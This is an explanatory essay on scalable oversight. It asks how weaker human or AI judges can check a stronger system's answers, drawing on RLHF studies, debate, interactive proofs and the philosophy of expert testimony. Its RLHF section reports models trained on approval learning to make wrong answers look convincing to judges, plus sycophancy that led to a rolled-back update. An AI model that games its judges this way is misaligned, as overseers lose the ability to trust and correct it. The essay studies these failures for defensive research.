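# Whether Weaker Judges Can Be Given the Reasons Behind a Stronger System's Conclusions

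## Judging answers one cannot check

Developers train and correct AI systems largely by having a person or another AI model judge the systems' answers. On many tasks, the judge is now less capable than the system. Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways such a judge can still supervise well. One question in this field is whether the judge can be given the reasons that make a stronger system's answer correct, or only evidence that the answer is probably right.

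A case from April 2026 illustrates most of the problem. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed it some sixty years earlier. He had defined a score for such sets and guessed that the highest possible score drops to exactly one as the numbers in the set grow. Price did not know this history. The model returned "what looked like a right solution", as he put it in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026), and he sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted specialists. One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, had got stuck trying to prove the same conjecture. Lichtman called the raw text "quite poor" and said it took an expert to sift through and understand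 it. The proof was right, and Lichtman and Terence Tao have since shortened it to bring out the main idea.

It could easily have been wrong and looked much the same to Price. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research-level problems, called First Proof. Scientific American reported that when the organisers themselves tried language models on the problems, they got confident proofs of all ten, of which two were correct. Specialists also make mistakes. OpenAI recounts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it first thought its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after outside experts reviewed it. For the next round, in June, the organisers paid graders to spend two days at Harvard reading the models' answers. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, described the work in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test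 yet* (2026) as "kind of a painful, thankless task".

Judges also have much more to read than they used to. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete certificates for 42% of them from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs automatically. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. If a result has a certificate, the judge only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Otherwise somebody has to read the proof, which most people cannot do.

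### Training on approval

A mistaken judgment does more damage when developers train a model on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In a common variant, another AI model supplies the ratings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that training relies heavily on such ratings in areas like creative writing and experimental design, where no program can grade the answer.

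An answer's correctness, a person's approval of it, and the reward model's prediction of that approval are three different things. Training favors answers with high predicted approval, in the hope that they will also be correct.

Simple arithmetic shows when that hope fails. Let *q* be the share of the system's answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. The approval rate is then *qa* + (1 − *q*)*f*. Training can raise this rate by raising *q*, as intended, or by raising *f*, which means making wrong answers look better. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises its chance of approval by *a* − *f*. If the judge cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones at all, *a* equals *f*, so making answers correct does not raise approval, though presenting them better still can.

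Approving a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, as Elasky and colleagues point out. Human judges also have known biases. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tend to prefer responses that match the user's existing beliefs, and that optimising for such preferences sometimes made responses less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

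*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on human judges. The researchers trained two small models on approval and compared people's verdicts on the models' answers before and after training. In the reading comprehension task, evaluators saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. The thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

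For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on chatbot users' preferences and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot mostly wrote only a couple of simple tests. All the figures below come from human judges.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
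|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. In the first row it fell by 1.8 points, which *The Policy Cliff* (2025) compares with the 9.4-point rise in approval. The last column, *f*, rose by 18 to 24 points. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so laziness does not explain the increase in *f*. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

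It is unclear how much this tells us about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage the question was about. The model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens of the passage, which in roughly 87% of cases did not contain enough to settle the answer. When a model cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound right. They reran the general reading set-up with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy fell back to near chance, though even then they did not see the reward rise while correctness fell. They did not repeat the human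 study and made only small checks on the programming task, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the critique posted as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many companies without a leading laboratory's computing budget also truncate texts, and that a reward model without the passage represents a person who has no time to check a long source. The second defence is reasonable, but it changes what the experiment tests. The human evaluators did make more mistakes on those models' answers, which shows what can happen when the reward comes from a judge who cannot check. But that result is a poor estimate of how much standard RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general worry, which they call clearly true in theory. Their rerun even supports half of it, since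 restoring the full text led to honest improvement being rewarded.

### Four kinds of capability gap

A judge may be unable to check an answer for several reasons. The simplest is missing information. In one common experiment, the judge must answer a question about a story that only the system has read. The judge would need no help if they could read the right page, so a quotation gives them most of what they need, as long as they can trust that it is genuine.

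A judge may also have the whole text but too little time to read it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. These readers could understand everything in the stories, so a pointer to the right paragraph would have helped them nearly as much as another twenty minutes.

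A judge can also have all the relevant information and still go wrong for lack of skill. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, and the system it judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. The judge already sees the whole puzzle, so there is no missing fact to give it. Splitting the work into pieces that the judge can manage may help. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organiser who has to approve a long schedule. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and breaks at least one, checking a single requirement picked at random exposes the fault with probability at least 1/*J*, and the organiser can keep checking.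 They also prove that a series of small checks can be reliable where one big check with the same total effort is not, but only if each small check takes little enough effort to make up for the splitting.

Last, the judge may lack the concepts the answer uses. The proof that Price obtained depends on a formula that is well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics, but nobody had thought to apply it to this kind of question. Lichtman and Tao already knew the mathematics and needed only the idea of using it there, so even a badly written text was enough for them. Someone who has never studied number theory cannot get the same understanding from that text, even if it is rewritten well.

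A lack of concepts is the hardest gap for explanation to bridge, because the judge needs those concepts to understand the explanation. Defining a term brings in further terms. A patient judge could work through all of them, but would have learned a good deal of number theory by the end. The explanation would then have succeeded by teaching the judge the subject, which is slower and less certain than passing on the reasons. A judge who lacks a fact can also usually say which one, while a judge who lacks a concept often cannot say what is missing and is badly placed to tell whether a simplified version is fair.

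Some philosophers think that mathematics as a whole is moving into this position. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that recent AI proofs, up to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, have not given people that understanding. Their definition of proof seems too strict, since an argument's validity doesn't depend on who can read it. But they are right that a question can be settled while the people who asked it still don't see why the answer holds, which leaves a judge assured of the answer but without the reasons for it.

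The four gaps can occur together, and the evidence on them is uneven. Experimenters can create an information gap by hiding a text, and a time gap by setting a time limit. They cannot remove a concept that an adult already has, so they must find judges who never had it. Success with readers who are short of time therefore does not establish that a method works for readers who lack the relevant concepts.

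### Testing oversight while experts can still check

Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach and pass broadly human-level performance. Methods for doing this are hard to test, because if nobody can check the answers, nobody can tell whether the method worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task on which the model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model as well as they can without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result at the end.

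Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Their participants could chat freely with an unreliable assistant while answering specialised exam questions or the timed reading questions. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The study had only five people per task, and the analysis left out one from each group who had done too well unaided to count as a non-expert. More recently, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the design to software. The users could neither fully specify nor verify the programs they wanted, and the expert evaluators took no part in producing them. The design always needs experts who can grade the answers, so it can only test a method at levels where the method is not yet indispensable.

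Such tests also need a baseline, usually consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge decides, in some versions after asking questions. This is close to asking a chatbot a hard question and then asking it to explain its answer. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This is a severe test of the judge, and Elasky and colleagues argue that it can make consultancy look artificially weak, so they let the consultant defend whatever answer it produced.

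Three proposals aim to do better than that. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems argue against each other before the judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge hears the arguments and the best available objections to them, then decides which side won.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, trains assistants to help the judge evaluate answers, for instance by pointing out flaws. The judge also evaluates these assistants, with help from simpler ones.

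Weak-to-strong supervision trains a stronger system on labels from a weaker one, in the hope that the stronger system will become more accurate than those labels. Burns and colleagues tested this method on language models. The weaker system acts as the judge, but it gets no explanation of the stronger system's answers.

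## Having the reasons, and having evidence that a conclusion is right

When GPT-5.4 Pro returned its answer to Erdős's problem, Liam Price had a proof that he could not assess. Once specialists had read it and vouched for it, he had excellent grounds for believing the result. Lichtman and Tao also understood why the proof worked, well enough to shorten it.

Three terms distinguish these positions. A verdict is only the judgement that an answer is right or wrong. Assurance is evidence that an answer is probably right, and someone can have a lot of it without knowing why the answer is right. Reasons are the considerations that make a conclusion correct, and a person has them only if they grasp how those considerations support it, which Price did not, even with every line of the proof on his screen.

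### Reasons and causes

In everyday speech, "reason" also covers whatever led someone to say something. Suppose a system answers a question correctly because the user's wording hinted at the answer, then writes a valid proof when the user asks for an explanation. The proof contains the reasons for the answer, even though the system didn't use it to reach the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports the actual cause, so a faithful explanation here would mention the hint, but that would not show that the answer is true.

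A conclusion can also be false even when we have a complete account of what caused it. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) write in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong". They propose a test for whether people can fully explain how a model works, in which each explanation pairs a claim about what some part of the model does with evidence that the part does it. In one example, part of a model computes a U-shaped curve of risk against age, lowest at 50, and a little calculus confirms the shape. The calculus is not evidence that real people's risk is lowest at 50.

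Knowing what produced a conclusion can still be good evidence that it is right, as when someone learns that a sum came from a working calculator. But the judge has to know the true cause, and Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that a model's step-by-step account can omit factors that biased its answer. They therefore set aside the model's inner workings and ask whether a person can check what the explanation contains.

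### Trusting someone who has the reasons

Laypeople were in the weaker judge's position long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asks what entitles them to believe experts. He answers that person B can have good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe something. Hardwig thinks B's belief can be rational even if B hasn't done the research, couldn't do it, and doesn't understand A's evidence. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and increasingly so as the society learned more. Hardwig himself struggled with first-year calculus and failed, and he suspects that no amount of effort would get him the evidence for relativity.

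Hardwig adds that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim gets no stronger when B learns that A has one. This seems wrong on an ordinary view of evidence, since learning that a reliable physicist accepts a claim should raise one's confidence in it. Hardwig admits that the word "evidence" is open to dispute and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. Someone at the end of this chain must have examined the matter itself. If only the stronger system has done so, everyone else's reasons depend on that system.

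Experts often rely on each other's conclusions without having all the reasons for them, as a weaker judge might. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

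Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer when they suspect that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Bad faith matters less among peers, who can detect it by testing each other's arguments. Laypeople can't do this, so they depend heavily on the expert's honesty. Developers who train an AI system on a judge's approval reward it for convincing the judge, and a similar interest would make a layperson wary of a human expert.

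Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig had made trust too blind. He considers a novice who hears two experts disagree, and distinguishes two ways the novice might learn from their arguments. In direct argumentative justification, the novice becomes justified in believing an argument's premises and that they support its conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, the novice infers from how an expert argues that this expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. For example, a novice who cannot tell whether one expert's answers are sound can still see that this expert answers every point the other makes, while the other never manages a reply.

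Direct justification comes close to having the reasons. Indirect justification gives only assurance that the conclusion is right, and Goldman warns that the signs it relies on are easy to fake. Quick, smooth replies may suggest mastery, but coached witnesses give them too. Language models are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so judges can learn almost nothing from their fluency about whether a conclusion is right.

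Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence a novice could use: whether other experts agree, how third parties rate the experts, what interests and biases the experts have, and how often they have been right before. He doubts that agreement counts for much when it comes from followers repeating a guru's opinions. Much the same doubt applies when a thousand copies of one model give the same answer. A track record looks more useful, since a judge can score a system's past answers without understanding how it reached them. But someone must have found the right answers to those earlier questions, and the new question must resemble them. A system that has just surpassed every human expert has no such record on the questions where the judge most needs one.

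### What being told leaves out

The philosopher Alison Hills has worked out in detail what understanding adds to knowledge. She set out her account in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). Suppose that you wonder whether eating meat is wrong, and a trustworthy friend tells you that it is, without saying why. Hills accepts that you may now know that it is wrong. You don't yet understand why, because understanding takes a set of abilities that the friend's word has not given you:

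- to follow someone else's explanation of why the claim is true
- to explain it in your own words
- to draw the conclusion from the reason
- to draw the right conclusion in a similar case, from a similar reason
- to supply the reason when given the conclusion
- to supply the right reason in a similar case

Hills compares these abilities to practical skills such as swimming, which people acquire through practice and rarely from a description.

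The similar cases matter most, because someone with a good memory can manage much of the rest. Hills quotes an example from Karen Jones about a man called Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When people explain why a subtle remark is sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he can't apply the explanation to the next subtle remark he hears.

Hills writes about morality, but the same test works for a proof. If one assumption is changed, someone who has the reasons can often tell whether the argument still works, or at least knows where to look, while someone who has only assurance about the original result has to go back to the expert.

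*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that her list is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters, and treats moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. On both views, understanding is an ability, and people do not normally gain an ability by hearing that something is true.

### The verification argument

These ideas suggest an argument that a weaker judge cannot be given the reasons at all:

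1. To have the reasons for a conclusion, one must grasp how they support it.
2. To grasp how they support it, one must be able to verify the steps.
3. The judge cannot verify the steps.
4. The judge's capacity is fixed.

Therefore, the judge cannot be given the reasons. The first three premises imply that the judge doesn't have them now, and premise 4 implies that this won't change.

People can have reasons in part, so a judge who cannot be given all of them may still be given some. Merry and colleagues give the example of a patient who learns that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate. The patient understands this, which is more than a verdict, without understanding the drug trials behind it. Someone might reject premise 1 because people often seem, like this patient, to have a reason without seeing how it works. But the patient does see how a calmer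 heart could ease the anxiety and takes the rest of the support on trust, so the example is compatible with premise 1.

Premise 2 is harder to defend, because "verify the steps" can mean checking either that an argument's premises are true or that they support its conclusion. A juror can see how a security video would clear the defendant without being able to tell whether someone has tampered with it. Goldman calls claims that a novice understands but cannot assess "epistemically esoteric". If a trustworthy technician vouches for the video, the juror has the reasons for acquittal, but relies on the technician's assurance that the video is genuine. Mathematicians rely on assurance in the same way when they use a published theorem whose proof they have never read. If having reasons required verifying everything, Hardwig's physicists would not have the reasons for their own result, and hardly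 anyone would have the reasons for any conclusion.

The premise is much more plausible if it applies only to the inferences between statements. Someone who would accept an invalid inference as readily as a valid one does not see how the valid one supports its conclusion. But the judge may not need to check every inference. Debate, for example, is meant to narrow a disagreement to one step that the judge can check.

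Premise 3 depends on what help the judge has. A person who cannot verify a long argument alone in an afternoon might manage it in small pieces, or with trained assistants pointing out the flaws. But Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A judge may also check every piece and still not understand the whole. Merry and colleagues point out that someone can know how a model computes the risk from age and the risk from blood pressure without knowing whether it adds the two or multiplies them.

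The obvious objection to premise 4 is that people learn. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes transmission from propagation. Transmission is the usual way of learning from what others say and gives second-hand knowledge, whereas propagation is a form of teaching that leaves the learner with first-hand knowledge. A judge who cannot receive reasons by transmission might still get them by propagation. But a decision may be due long before the judge has learned enough, and some people may never learn enough, as Hardwig suspected was true of him with relativity. Zhang and colleagues build a version of premise 4 into their model by assuming that the reviewer's knowledge and tools stay the same throughout a review.

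The main weakness of the argument is that premises 2 and 3 rely on different meanings of "verify". Premise 2 is believable if verifying only requires being able to follow the links, while premise 3 is most often true if verifying means checking everything. A judge who lacks information can usually follow the links once someone supplies the facts, and a judge who lacks time could check any given link but not all of them. Lack of skill is a mixed case, since people can often follow a solution they could not have found. Only a judge who lacks the concepts fails in both senses, so the argument is strongest for that judge, and it holds until the judge learns them.

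### Near certainty without understanding

Even where the verification argument succeeds, it doesn't limit how strong a judge's evidence can be that a conclusion is right. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s how to provide extremely strong evidence that a conclusion is right without revealing any of the reasons behind it.

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions before deciding. The procedure must be complete, meaning an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning no prover, however clever, can get a false claim accepted except with low probability. The proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing beyond the fact that the claim is true.

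In a standard example, the prover claims that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In each round, the prover takes a valid colouring, swaps the three colours around at random, and hides each country's colour under its own locked cover. The verifier picks a border, and the prover unlocks the two countries on either side. If their colours match, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise, the prover and verifier start another round with a new random swap.

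If the map has 20 borders and no valid colouring exists, at least one border must be wrong in every round. A random pick finds it with probability at least 1/20, so a false claim passes 60 rounds with probability at most 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. After 200 rounds the probability is below 1 in 25,000. Yet in each round the verifier sees only two different colours in random order, which anyone could produce by rolling dice. Roughly, cryptographers call a proof zero knowledge if a program without the prover's secret could produce a record of the conversation that nobody could feasibly tell from a real one.

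The verifier ends up nearly certain that the map has a valid colouring but has no idea what the colouring is. A more capable verifier would learn no more from the procedure, even though the colouring itself is simple enough for a child to understand. The verifier also doesn't have to believe that the prover is honest or well informed, whereas a layperson's trust in an expert depends on the expert's character or reputation.

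The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is a different case because the reasons were published. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that mathematicians at OpenAI used AI to show that it sometimes can. The company released a paper and a version in Lean, which took another 17 hours to write and verify. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can run the Lean check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

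Someone who has never seen a differential equation can therefore be nearly certain that the formal statement is true. The Lean file contains every step of the proof, but running the check doesn't help that person understand any of them. Lean verifies the steps without understanding them. A patient person could do the same by applying Lean's rules by hand, and still have no idea why the fluid breaks down.

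A judge may need to be able to verify the steps in order to grasp the support, but that ability is not enough. So a method that gets the judge past premise 3 of the verification argument, by making every step checkable, may still leave the judge without the reasons. A specialist has a better chance of getting them from the paper.

The check also leaves open whether the formal statement is the question people wanted answered. Howlett reported in the Scientific American article *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The result concerns a fluid that starts at rest, and the official wording allows an outside force to act on it. Lean can't settle whether a breakdown under such a force is what mathematicians cared about. A judge needs some understanding even to know what the check has shown.

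The dispute over the proof also shows how different the causes of a conclusion can be from the reasons for it. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute was bitter enough that Live Science ran the headline *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*. The proof's origin matters a great deal for credit but doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

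### Random checks on a schedule

Most questions people ask AI systems have no Lean certificate, so a person has to check the answers. Zhang and colleagues work out how much assurance that person can get, using their example of the conference schedule, here written by a language model. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement: each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or room must not overlap. The organiser then draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, drawing the requirement that these two sessions not overlap exposes the conflict, regardless of the model's answer.

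If a schedule violates exactly one of 20 requirements, 60 perfect checks miss the fault about 4.6% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the map. But people make mistakes. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, the probability of completing all 60 without a mistake is 0.99^60, or about 55%. If every mistake makes a good schedule fail, the organiser rejects about 45% of good schedules.

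The table compares this with simply checking each of the 20 requirements once.

| Method | Correct execution per check | Chance of missing the one fault, at most | Chance that a good schedule passes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 random checks | 100% | 4.6% | 100% |
| 60 random checks | 99% | 4.8% | 55% |
| Each of 20 requirements once | 99% | 1% | 82% |

The full check is better on both counts and takes a third of the work. Random draws need about three times as many checks as there are requirements to find a single fault with 95% probability, however long the list is. The ratio is even higher in Zhang and colleagues' example, where there are 100 requirements and a person executes 90% of checks correctly. The organiser then needs 332 passed checks to reach the same 5% target. They note that going through all 100 once would be enough if nobody made a mistake.

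Random checks are worthwhile when any error would show up in many places. Suppose a system claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. In a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the checker picks a random string *t* of zeros and ones, calculates A(B*t*) and C*t*, and compares the results. If C is wrong anywhere, the results differ for at least half of all possible strings, so five checks carried out without mistakes miss the error at most about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such checks can meet targets that one direct multiplication misses, given the same total effort. Their calculation relies on assumed figures for the difficulty of each task, and when they halve the figure for direct multiplication, it meets the targets too.

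The general results cover any sequence of checks with known error rates. Let *q* be the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person executes a check correctly. A false claim then passes a check, as the person carries it out, with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). For the 20-requirement schedule, this bound is 1 − 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.9505. The person starts with a score of 1, divides it by the bound after each pass, and rejects the claim after any failure. To keep the probability of accepting a false claim to at most δ, they accept only once the score reaches 1/δ. When δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20, which takes 60 passes.

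The soundness theorem states that the probability that a false claim ever reaches the threshold is at most δ, whatever strategy the system uses. The proof relies on the fact that the score does not rise on average when the claim is false. The person is then like a gambler who starts with one coin in a game that is fair at best, and who has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 coins. The bound holds even if the rounds are not independent and the system adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

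The completeness theorem covers true claims. Let *a* be the lowest probability that an honest system gives an adequate answer in a round. If there are enough rounds to reach the threshold, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of *a* × *c* over those rounds. With perfect answers and 99% execution, this minimum is the 55% above. The actual probability can be higher because some slips do no harm. To guarantee 90% acceptance over 60 rounds, the organiser would have to execute about 99.8% of checks correctly. Adding checks makes false acceptance less likely but also gives a true claim more chances to fail.

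Both theorems require demanding assumptions. The claim must have a definite answer, and neither the claim nor the records can change during the review. Someone has to justify *q* from the structure of the task, as the complete list makes possible for the schedule. The execution rate *c* is harder to justify, because it has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the system gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse. An average success rate from a group of volunteers would not establish that. Completeness, unlike soundness, assumes an honest system. Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

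Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another questioned it, without prescribed checks or a threshold. On 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's initially correct answers and 15% of its initially wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same judge accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was correct. A stronger pair did better on the same questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weaker judge may have challenged only the claims it partly understood. Asking questions is evidently not enough if the judge cannot tell good replies from bad ones.

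The schedule is also an easy case because the full reason it has no conflicts is that every requirement holds. An organiser who checks the whole list of requirements has the reasons, while one who checks a sample has assurance, although both make the same simple comparisons. A difficult proof can rarely be divided into such simple checks, because its individual steps can be as hard to follow as the whole.

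### When assurance is enough

A natural response to the verification argument is to accept it and ask why the judge needs the reasons. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes a similar point against Hills. It grants that testimony can give knowledge but not understanding, yet denies that anyone would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony. Hardwig goes further and argues that people who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who defer to experts. Hills herself accepts that some people are better off finding someone who can tell them what to do.

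For many decisions this response is right. An engineer who needs to know whether a matrix product is correct can rely on Freivalds' test. Asking for the reasons as well would take time and would not make the product any more correct.

Assurance has a narrower reach than understanding, however, because a certificate for one claim does not extend to the next. Hills values understanding partly because it lets people judge correctly in new circumstances. If a speaker cancels, an organiser who knows which requirements were tight can see what has to move, while one who knows only that the schedule passed has to run the review again. That may matter little to a judge who can always repeat the check, but it matters a lot if the check took specialists two days, or if nobody notices that the circumstances have changed.

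The strongest kinds of assurance are also unavailable for many of the questions people want advice on. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees exclude contested judgements, creative work and questions about people's preferences, because these have no settled standard of truth to check against. The guarantees also exclude questions whose evidence is out of reach. No one can write a complete list of requirements for a good economic policy, and Lean cannot certify that a policy is good. A judge who can't follow the argument for a policy has to rely on the system's track record and apparent honesty, as Hardwig's layperson does with an expert.

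## Debate in theory: settling a claim by checking one step

A judge who cannot check a system's answer could ask a second, equally capable system to look for mistakes in it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a game. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each give an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems to win it. A trained system can then answer questions without a debate.

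"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have picked the wrong winner, so the debate goes on until one side has nothing left to say that might change the judge's mind.

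Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because a debater who changes arguments loses. Bob needs to expose only one flaw, even if Alice made several other points. (In debating competitions, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving a point unanswered.) These rules keep a debate to a single line of argument, so it can be short even when the full list of considerations is very long.

The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each side does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. It fails in some arguments with conspiracy theorists, but they can change the subject, which the rules of debate forbid.

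### What an opponent adds

To see how far such a judge could get in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, *H*, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly. The problems *H* can then settle depend on who is allowed to speak.

| Who speaks | When the judge accepts a claim *q* | Problems the judge can settle |
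|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *H*(*q*) | P |
| Alice, unopposed | there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Both in turn, for polynomially many turns | there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z*, and so on | PSPACE |

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even when they are hard to find. A large sudoku is an example. A judge who hears one unopposed argument can confirm that such a problem has a solution. The claim that Black can win a game of Go from a given position is harder to confirm. Alice could show the judge a sequence of moves in which Black wins, but White may have played badly in it. To prove the claim in writing, she would need to give Black's reply to every move White might make. If White has 200 possible moves each turn, that is about 10²³ lines of play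 for the first ten exchanges alone.

With an opponent, Alice can just play the game. If Black has a winning strategy and she plays perfectly, she wins whatever Bob does, and a novice can count the score at the end. In the table, "there is" and "for every" alternate as the moves do.

PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP and, nearly all computer scientists believe, much more. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, perfect debate leads some polynomial-time judge to the right answer. They offer this only as an analogy, since they don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The result suggests that the judge's weakness need not limit the system.

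Debate has this advantage over a single written argument, but not over every method that uses one prover. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that one prover can also convince a weak judge of any true claim in PSPACE if the judge may ask random questions. But that method requires translating the claim into algebra, which nobody knows how to do for an ordinary disagreement. Debate can use ordinary arguments, which people already know how to make.

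### One false entry among 1,024

Suppose a charity has received 1,024 donations and Alice says they add up to $51,300. The true total is $51,200. The judge has time for a few small additions and one look at the ledger.

In the first round, Alice has to split her total. She says that the first 512 donations come to $25,700 and the last 512 to $25,600, and the judge confirms that these add up to $51,300. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Bob has done the sums and disputes the first half. Alice splits that half into two groups of 256, Bob disputes one of those, and they continue until, after ten rounds, they are arguing about a single donation. Alice says that donation 389 was $150. The judge opens the ledger, finds $50, and declares Bob the winner.

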